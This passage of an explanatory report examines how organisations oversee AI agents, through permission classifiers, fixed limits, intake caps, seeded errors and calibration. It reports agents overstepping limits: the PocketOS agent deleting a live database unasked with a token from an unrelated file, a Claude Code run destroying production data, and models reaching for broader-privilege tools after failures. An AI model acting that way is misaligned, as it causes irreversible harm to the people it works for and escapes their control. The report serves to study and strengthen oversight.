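A person also has to decide whether to overrule a denial. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a denial. Claude Code lists blocked actions so that a user can allow Claude to retry one, but the approval must be specific. For example, a user who says "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) must also name the branch. According to Anthropic's changelog, since 30 October users have been able to approve a blocked action from this list only if they can read the whole action.

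In Claude Code, appeals usually go to the developer who wants the work finished. That may be acceptable for a small change to the developer's own project, but an appeal over a blocked payment should go to someone who did not request the payment and has the authority to release it.

Appeals reveal false alarms but not misses, because nobody appeals against an approval. In OpenAI's example, an auditor who examined only the 7 denials would miss any dangerous action among the 713 approvals. The payment company's daily sample should therefore include exceptions that the reviewer model cleared, as well as unflagged payments.

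COSO says that monitoring systems also need to be monitored. In one of its examples, a company retrains its expense-monitoring model if too many of the alerts are false or the model misses too many real problems. Before the new version goes live, people test it side by side with the old one, and both the control's owner and the reviewers have to approve it.

The company must also keep evidence if it relies on the reviewer model for its financial reporting. COSO says a company relies on AI when a manager approves a match between accounting records based only on the AI's output. The company should then record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples and show how it resolved exceptions. The requirements can be lighter if a person repeats the match independently, at least for a sample.

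Finally, people keep the decisions where a mistake would be especially serious. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. Some customers reserve different decisions for people. At the healthcare technology company Garner Health, Vorwerck found a manager who had configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

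Claude Code can enforce such a checkpoint with a fixed rule that always requires a person's approval. But these rules match the text of a command. The command "git push" sends code to a shared server, and a rule for commands that begin with those words will miss the same operation written with an extra option between them. Anthropic suggests adding a program that inspects the full command. An organisation using the checkpoint should then test it with several versions of the command before relying on it.

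## The case for fixed limits and controlled intake before review

Supporters of fixed limits regard review as the last defence. They want the organisation to restrict what a run can do and how much work can arrive before a person or a model judges any output. A forged email about new bank details may fool a reviewer, but an assistant without permission to change supplier records can't redirect the money. Auto mode never approves data exfiltration, which is close to a fixed limit, but a model still decides which actions count as exfiltration.

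### Two deleted databases

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to help move a website to Amazon's cloud. Claude advised him to keep the site separate from DataTalks.Club, a live course platform. He put it on the same infrastructure anyway to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata.

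Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a record of what it manages. He had changed computers and left that record behind, so Terraform began building duplicates of systems that already existed. While Claude was removing the duplicates, it loaded the old record, which listed the live platform. It then said it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the record. Grigorev was watching and let it continue because the step "looked logical". The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups. Amazon found a surviving copy and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) also reported the incident.

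A formal approval prompt would probably not have helped, because Grigorev thought the command covered only the duplicates. Deletion protection, which he turned on afterwards, would have blocked the deletion of the database until somebody switched the protection off.

In April an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026), drawing on the founder's account, reports that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. Although nobody had told it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production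 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, identifies two missing limits. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment. Deletions made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but those requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

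The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a person asked to approve the command might not have realised that the volume held live data. If the token had worked only in the test environment, the request would have failed.

Two accidents can't show how often limits work better than approval, and careful review of Grigorev's Terraform plan might have prevented the deletion. He has since added protection and separate backups, and he now also reviews every plan and runs the commands by hand.

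### Seven limits for the payment assistant

The payment company could set the following limits before deciding who reviews what. The figures are invented.

| Limit | Setting | Failure it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The assistant can prepare payments and propose changes to supplier records, but cannot put either into effect. | A forged email redirects a supplier's money. |
| Isolated environment | It opens invoices on a machine with no general internet access. | Hidden instructions in an invoice make it send the supplier list to an outsider. |
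| Spending ceilings | Without a senior approver, it can prepare at most $10,000 per payment and $1.5 million a day. | A fault inflates hundreds of payments by modest amounts. |
| Format and business-rule checks | The currency must match the order, and the account must be on the supplier list. | A misread invoice becomes a payment in the wrong currency. |
| Staged release | Payments wait in a batch until 4 p.m. | The money has gone before anyone notices a mistake made that morning. |
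| Expiry times | Each access token works for one run. | Another program finds an old token and uses it. |
| Authority to stop and roll back | Anyone in the accounts team can halt the batch, but only the financial controller can restart it. | Staff watch errors spread while they look for someone with permission to act. |

Permissions can be much narrower than a list of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also covers the details of each request, such as the amount and recipient, the data that comes back, and the powers an agent may pass to another agent. The assistant could have permission to prepare one payment, to the account on file for the supplier named in the order, instead of a general permission to "prepare payments".

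Organisations usually grant far more access than this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud users and programs used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Broad access saves people from having to ask again, and unused permissions cause no visible harm until something goes wrong.

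An agent with a choice of tools may also pick a more powerful one than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broader ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six models used a broader tool in more than 30% of cases.

Models chose broader tools more often after temporary failures, such as a dropped connection. GPT-5.2 was among the more careful models, with a rate below 10%. It chose a broader tool 5 times at the start, 13 times after trying one narrow tool, and 35 times after trying two. Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped less once tools began to fail. The PocketOS agent behaved similarly when it met an obstacle and found a token with wider access. Newer models may behave better, but a company that withholds the broad tool doesn't have to rely on that.

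### Citigroup's missing ceiling

The clearest comparison of fixed limits with human confirmation comes from a trading error that did not involve generative AI. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares on 2 May 2022 but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion.

A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system let traders override. Hard blocks, which traders could not override, stopped $248 billion of the order. A second screen then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

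Automatic controls blocked or suspended most of what was left. The trading program was also designed to spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million.

In this case, the hard blocks stopped more than half of the order, while the two human confirmations stopped none of it. No hard block limited the total value of an order. A Bank of England notice on the incident concludes that such a block would have stopped all $444 billion. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013.

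Limits need an owner and testing like any other control, and the ones Citigroup had did not get enough attention. Its ceiling for a single item in an order was $2 billion, which the FCA considered too high to be effective. When markets became volatile early in the pandemic, Citigroup also loosened a control that suspended live orders, then failed to review whether the new setting worked.

The payment company needs a ceiling on the total for the same reason. Suppose its 400 daily payments average $3,000, for a total of $1.2 million, and a fault doubles every amount. Most payments would still be below the $10,000 ceiling, but the daily total would reach $1.5 million after about 250 payments. By then the company would have prepared $750,000 in overpayments. Staff can delete the payments if they are still waiting in the 4 p.m. batch, but if each payment leaves as soon as it is ready, the ceiling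 only limits the loss.

Someone also has to use the authority to stop. At Citigroup, the desk covering for absent colleagues did not escalate 284 alerts about the order, and another monitoring team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it. In the payment company, a needless halt delays some payments by only a few hours, so there is good reason to let junior staff order one.

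Reversing an agent's actions is harder than stopping the agent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's working information, which software can always restore, from its changes to the outside world, which may be impossible to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a mechanism for undoing an external effect such as a payment. The company should therefore rely mainly on the delay before release.

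To protect its data, an organisation can keep backups that the agent cannot delete, and practise restoring them. Grigorev had once trusted backups that he had never fully tested, so his system now builds a copy of the database from the backup every night and runs a query on it.

### Limiting how much work arrives

A company can restrict its own assistant but not the software its suppliers use. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation loses access to controls as agents interact across its boundaries. If suppliers' agents start sending five reminders and two corrected invoices where a clerk would have sent one email, the company can only decide what it accepts.

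Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, offers a general theory of such intake limits. It concerns institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where almost anyone can submit work and generative AI makes submissions cheap. Proper review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* is the time each one takes and *C* is the reviewers' available time. The payment company already breaks this condition, since its daily exceptions need an hour more than its reviewer has.

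Naito then assumes that the load, *V* × *L*, grows by a fixed percentage *g* each year, while capacity grows by a fixed amount, equal to a share *a* of its starting level. If capacity starts at *s* times the load, the two are equal when

(1 + *g*)ᵗ = *s*(1 + *at*).

The left side grows by compounding and the right side in a straight line, so the load must eventually overtake capacity, however large the initial margin. This is Proposition 1 of the paper. Taking logarithms gives the time at which it happens:

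*t* = [ln *s* + ln(1 + *at*)] ÷ ln(1 + *g*).

In the formula for the time until load exceeds capacity, the starting margin and capacity growth appear only inside logarithms, which rise slowly, whereas load growth is in the denominator. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity once adds 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4 years, because growth resumes from the lower level.

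Naito's proposal has three parts. The first is a score that estimates how much work a submission will cause by counting features, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references, without judging its quality. Naito divides each count by the median for the field, treats any ratio below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results, with weights if needed. An application with twice the median number of claims and three times the median length would score 6.

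The second part is a cap on reviewers' time, for example 100 hours a week. Reviewers carry unfinished work over to the next week instead of rushing it. This protects the quality of review, but the queue will keep growing if too much work comes in.

The third part is a route for submissions that exceed the ordinary score or the submitter's allowance. Naito sets four requirements for it:

- Nobody judges the content at this stage, because a model could get it wrong and a person would use up the time the cap is meant to protect.
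- The route takes no reviewer time that grows with the number of submissions.
- The submitter pays in the time of a person whose identity the institution has verified. A fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people.
- Every submission carries its own cost, so that no single payment or certificate clears a thousand of them.

To show that one system can meet all four, Naito describes a waiting room. A submitter shows identification, waits two hours multiplied by the degree of excess, and receives a code for one submission. A submission at eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. Naito does not recommend adopting this, because it would be especially hard on people with disabilities and people in remote places or poor countries.

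A company can use gentler methods. The payment company could automatically return any invoice that lacks an order number, with a note explaining how to find the number. If 15 of the 60 daily exceptions lack order numbers, the remaining 45 take 4.5 hours, which fits the reviewer's day. A company using coding agents could cap each team's open, unreviewed changes at the number its reviewers can handle.

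### When growth overtakes capacity

Suppose the payment company hires a second reviewer, so that it can review 100 exceptions a day, and improves its tools and training enough to review 5 more a day each month. Exceptions start at 60 a day and grow 10% a month. By month 10 they reach about 156 a day, but the company can review only 150.

| Starting capacity | Capacity added each month | Monthly growth in exceptions | First month over capacity |
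|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 15 |
| 200 | 5 | 10% | 17 |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 29 |

Doubling the starting capacity adds 7 months, while halving the growth rate adds 19. This comparison leaves out cost. The cost of two more reviewers is known, but slowing growth may mean turning away work the company wanted.

Growth of 10% a month is also extreme, since it more than triples the load in a year. The research repository arXiv has grown more slowly. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by just under 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. At 40% a year, the company's original capacity would last until month 74, and more than six years is long enough to redesign the whole process.

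The arXiv figures support Naito's assumption that load can compound where anyone may submit, and recent growth is faster than the 10% to 27% a year that the paper assumes. But the figures don't show that such growth will last. Naito cites research in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background, and notes that these were one-time increases. If everyone adopts the same tool, the load may jump and then level off, unless better tools keep arriving.

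The assumption doesn't fit an ordinary accounts department well. The number of genuine invoices depends on what the company buys, and a better assistant may produce fewer exceptions per invoice. Naito excludes caseloads that an institution controls for this reason. The assumption fits coding agents better, because any employee with access can start a hundred runs, although the company can limit those runs directly.

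Linear growth in review capacity is also an assumption. If capacity compounds too, the load must grow faster to overtake it. A profitable company might hire reviewers in proportion to its work, at least for a while, and reviewer models could expand capacity much faster than hiring. Naito replies that where a person is accountable, someone must also verify the AI's verification. That is a reason to check samples of the AI's reviews, but it doesn't show that a person must repeat every one.

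The benefits of the full design are also uncertain. In simulations with assumed ranges for growth and capacity, extra reviewing capacity alone lasted a median of five years, and the full design lasted eight. The full design's advantage disappeared in most simulations if submitters learned to evade the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might learn in one or two years. The limit on how many items each verified person may submit is more dependable, and it can be enough by itself if each item takes no longer to review than before.

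### Permitted actions, lost work and workarounds

Fixed rules can miss harm that arises from a series of permitted actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a system failure. The agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a Slack channel. Each action is permitted, but together they may reveal the key to everyone in the channel.

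Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, makes an agent's changes to files in a temporary copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. It records which results the agent used to produce which others, and applies its rules to the whole task before releasing anything. It cannot recall a message after release. In a test with 45 risky tasks, defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 before any harm took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so a real workload would probably include risks it does not cover. The result still supports checking the combined effect of an agent's actions, as a daily limit does for the total value of payments.

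Tight limits can also prevent useful work. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, even though researchers with AI tools can move from one result to the next in days. Naito replies that an overloaded institution rations attention anyway, through delay or careless review, and that an open rule is easier to challenge. This argument is persuasive only if the institution is really overloaded and keeps trying to expand its capacity. An organisation should count the sound work its limits block, just as it counts false alarms in review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging permission systems by wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent.

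People also find ways around limits. The science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get past arXiv's rule by having different co-authors submit the papers, because the rule counts submitters, not authors. Naito cites research showing that when the European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. At the payment company, a manager might split a $15,000 invoice into two payments of $7,500 to stay under the ceiling.

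The company can make it harder to split payments by adding up what goes to the same supplier over a week. It should enforce each limit in the system that holds the money or data, because the PocketOS agent avoided the delay on Railway's website by bypassing the site. If a legitimate $15,000 payment takes three weeks to approve, managers will keep looking for ways to split it, so the company also needs a quick official way to approve such payments.

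## Do people catch errors when there are many to review?

Fixed limits miss some errors, such as a small overpayment to a genuine supplier, and many organisations depend on people to find them. In a study of 86 deployed AI systems cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. In the payment example, the reviewer has so far caught 70% of the errors in the exception queue. Experiments suggest that this assumed rate is optimistic, though much depends on what people review and how.

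### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared its classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, where they approved or rejected permission requests in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

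The testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed.

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those, or about 5%. Adding the testers as a second check would therefore have reduced the number that went through from 116 to 110. The testers did better on the commands that the classifier blocked, stopping 137 of 937, or about 15%, so people and software seem to have found some of the same commands difficult to catch.

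The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed flat. Fatigue and habit are the obvious explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised where the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests when they saw it may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

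Other parts of the design may have made the testers less careful than they would be at work. The code wasn't theirs, and people in a test environment can reasonably assume that a mistake will do no damage. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers rejected, so readers can't compare false alarms.

The experiment's biggest limit is that it covers only one kind of decision, in which a person interrupts other work to judge a short piece of text. A clerk who has 6 minutes to check an invoice against an order should do better, but the result is strong evidence that quick permission prompts are a weak control.

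### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but they could still be reviewing them carefully. Suppose 2 requests in every 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject those two and approve the other 99.8%. A careless reviewer who approved both and rejected two harmless requests would have the same approval rate. To measure a catch rate, somebody has to know which items are faulty, which is why the experiment planted a faulty one.

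People can also have good reasons to review a request quickly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that participants adjusted their scrutiny to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. A developer can safely skim a request to list the files in a folder, for example. But some participants approved commands without examining them, and some accounts suggested that people could become less careful without noticing. Adjusting scrutiny to the perceived stakes also fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

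Many users seem to have decided that permission prompts aren't worth their attention. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. A plan describes the intended work in ordinary language, so they can compare it with what they wanted. To judge a permission request, they have to predict what a command will do, which may depend on facts that the command doesn't show, as in the PocketOS case.

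This contrast suggests asking people less often and about larger questions, such as whether the agent is doing the right work, while software checks individual commands. Similarly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It proposes that people make decisions at set points, chosen by risk and reversibility, and review in batches.

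However, the 39% may include rejections of sound plans, so it doesn't measure how often users catch errors. A fair comparison would require planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many users stop it, and Anthropic reports no such test.

### Catch rates outside coding

Experiments in other fields have found higher catch rates, though still well below 70%. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, discussed in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking a language model's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings.

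The payment company's flags put 16 of the day's 20 wrong payments in front of a reviewer. The number that the reviewer stops depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Where the figure comes from | Wrong payments stopped, out of 16 flagged | Wrong payments sent, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Assumption in the example | 11 | 9 |
| 44% | Experts checking AI ratings | 7 | 13 |
| 25% to 33% | Physicians checking AI drafts | 4 or 5 | 15 or 16 |
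| 13.6% | Testers answering permission prompts | 2 | 18 |

None of these studies involved invoices, so the company would have to measure its own catch rate to know whether review saves more than it costs. The 60 daily reviews cost $300 at $5 each. If each error costs $200, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors prevents about $2,240 in losses a day, and one who catches 13.6% prevents about $435. At 5%, the testers' rate late in a session, review prevents only $160 in losses, less than the $300 it costs.

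Reviewers can put in effort and still miss errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed defects that produced no visible failure, yet felt confident, because they had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A clerk could make the same mistake by checking only that an invoice matches its order. A duplicate invoice would match too, so the clerk has to search for an earlier payment to catch it.

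### Why people miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

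Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more often than right when the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated and had a high error rate (12 in 40), so the figures can't predict performance in a clinic. But they show that a reviewer who could find the right answer alone may miss it after seeing a wrong one.

People also seem to defer to an AI more readily when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. Showing the invoice and the order side by side on an accounts screen could therefore reduce automation bias as well as save time.

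Another cause is the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search, which includes tasks such as screening luggage and reading medical scans. In studies it cites, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

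The analysis distinguishes between how well people can tell targets from harmless items and how much evidence they need before reporting a target. Making targets rarer had no reliable effect on that ability, but it raised the amount of evidence people needed by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

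If the effect carries over from pictures to payments, it strengthens the case for review by exception. Wrong payments make up 5% of the company's 400 daily payments but 27% of its exception queue. If reviewers caught 70% of errors in the queue but only 55% when reading every payment, a full review would let through 9 wrong payments a day, the same number as reviewing only the exceptions. The effect would also make a better AI harder to supervise, because its errors would be rarer.

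Adding reviewers doesn't always solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes did even worse. If each of three people has a probability *p* of being right and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

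*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. The company can avoid this by letting any one reviewer hold a payment, although it will then get more false alarms.

People also lose vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention while little happens. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search about 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After one in four displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

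That finding rests on people's own reports of their attention, and another explanation is that people demand more evidence when errors are rare. The two explanations suggest different remedies, though a company can try both. If rarity changes what reviewers expect, showing them more errors should help. If it bores them, they need shorter sessions or more varied work.

### Does overseeing AI weaken the overseer?

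Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about people who supervise automated systems. The more the system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state. They are then least prepared in the unusual cases where they are needed most.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that people become worse at spotting problems themselves after they start working with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was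 observational, so differences between the patients or changes in workload could explain part of the fall.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can examine them. Most are acceptable, so the person relies on quick judgements, such as trusting a fluent summary. As the agent does more of the work, the person practises less and gets worse at judging that work. New staff may never acquire the skill.

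The paper also describes the risk of a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's careless approval counts as success. Training could then favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show it happening in a deployed product.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They accept that better explanations and logs help, but not that these will solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong or can anchor the reader, and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. They answer the suggestion that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by saying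 that this depends on future advances, while current safety rules already require oversight.

There is good support for the argument that review fails under bad conditions, but less for the stronger claim that overseeing AI steadily damages a person's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that an accounts clerk gets worse at spotting wrong payments. The remedies they propose are sensible even if the damage turns out to be modest, because most of them also address boredom and automation bias.

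### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known fault that an organisation places among the items under review to measure how many faults reviewers catch. Airports have long used seeded errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, required in many countries, that projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

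Seeding known errors can also improve detection. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 displays with known targets, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the ordinary targets without a noticeable rise in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and depended on how closely the seeded targets resembled the ordinary ones. A company that seeds only duplicate payments may therefore make its reviewers better at finding duplicates but no better at finding payments to the wrong bank account.

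Other studies have found that showing people more of what they are looking for also increases false alarms. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on these. When half of these images showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research that tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms.

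Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was stronger when people received feedback after every item, probably because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that nothing was wrong. Reviewers should therefore hear promptly about each seeded error, but constant confirmation that payments were sound could make them less alert.

The payment company could seed two faulty payments a day, based on real errors. The payment system must block them even if the reviewer approves them. If the reviewer caught 28 of the 40 errors seeded over 20 working days, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, but the true rate could easily be from about 55% to 85%. That is precise enough to detect a reviewer who is approving payments without checking them. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 320 seeded errors, or 160 working days.

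Adding two seeded errors hardly changes an exception queue that already contains 16 errors. Seeding would make more difference in the daily sample of 20 released payments, where only about 1% are wrong. One seeded error a day would raise that share to about 6%, giving the person who checks the sample more reason to expect an error.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss errors planted as a test should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also recommend watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. But they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge individual performance. Staff who know the measures may also learn to satisfy them, for example by leaving a case open for six minutes without reading it.

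### First judgements, workload and unaided practice

Automation bias is a reason for reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's. *EduPanel* offers some indirect support for this. After seeing the model's ratings, experts revised only 21% of their own where the model was wrong. But they also revised only 17% where it was right, and a reviewer who never changes their mind gains little from the AI. The experiment doesn't show how the same experts would have done without making a first judgement.

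The way a question is asked also affects how many errors people miss. On the labelling platform, Epping and colleagues combined nine people's answers for each image. When people answered yes or no, the groups missed about 28% of cancerous cells. Other participants gave a probability, and the researchers used images with known answers to correct for their tendency to guess too low. Those groups missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. The company can't have nine people read each invoice, but it could ask its reviewer how likely a payment is to be wrong and hold the payment if that probability is above a fairly low threshold.

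Reviewers catch fewer errors during long sessions, which is a reason to limit their workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending more actions to that person can make the system less safe. Suppose the payment company raises its exceptions from 60 to 120 and flags 18 wrong payments instead of 16. If the extra work lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 50%, the reviewer stops 9 wrong payments instead of 11. The paper's results come from a model, not tests on people, so the company would have to find its own limit. It could compare the catch rate for seeded errors in the first and last hours of a shift, and split the queue between two people if the rate drops.

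Finally, an organisation can reserve some cases for people to handle without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work to preserve skill, and rotation between tasks to prevent fatigue. They cite a 1996 flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy that tested a short period of unaided work. Participants were poor at noticing failures in an automated engine monitor. After doing the monitoring themselves for 10 minutes, they detected more failures once the automation resumed.

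At the payment company, each accounts clerk might match five invoices a day without seeing the assistant's result. These invoices should include ordinary ones as well as difficult ones, because a new clerk who has handled only exceptions may not know what a normal invoice from each supplier looks like. The company can then compare the clerks' answers with the assistant's and investigate every difference, which may reveal unflagged errors that reviewers had also missed.

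## Can software pick out the outputs that need a person?

A reviewer can only catch errors that reach the exception queue. In the payment example, software flags 16 of the day's 20 wrong payments, and the company releases the other 4 without anyone seeing them. That 80% detection rate is an assumption. Whether a real company could come close to it depends on which signals it uses to flag payments. The simplest signal, the model's own estimate of how sure it is, has a poor record.

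### What a confidence score should mean

Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the system is right. Of 200 payments that the assistant scores at 90%, about 180 should be correct. If only 150 are, the assistant is overconfident, and the company will release 50 wrong payments instead of the 20 it expected.

To pick out exceptions, the assistant's scores have to rank the payments, with lower scores for the wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. The assistant is right on 380 of its 400 daily payments, so if it scored every payment at 95%, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which ones to review. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for scores that carry no information and 1 for a perfect ranking.

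In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and state its probability of solving each one. An audit removed 13 problems, and the model attempted the other 87. The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, so they were a fair guide to which problems to try first. But the AUROC would be the same if every probability were 30 points too high, so it doesn't measure how many problems the model will solve.

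Which property matters more depends on how the company chooses exceptions. If the reviewer has time for 50 payments a day, the system only has to put the 50 most doubtful ones first. If the company instead reviews every payment whose estimated chance of error is above a break-even point, such as 3.6% for an average payment, the estimates have to be accurate. A payment with a true error risk of 6% would go out unreviewed if the assistant scored it at 2%.

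### Why stated confidence can mislead

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that when a model reports 95% confidence, the number is just more generated text. The model does not look up its past results to produce it. It has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they do. Reid and colleagues list frequent misstatement of confidence among the ways language models are unreliable.

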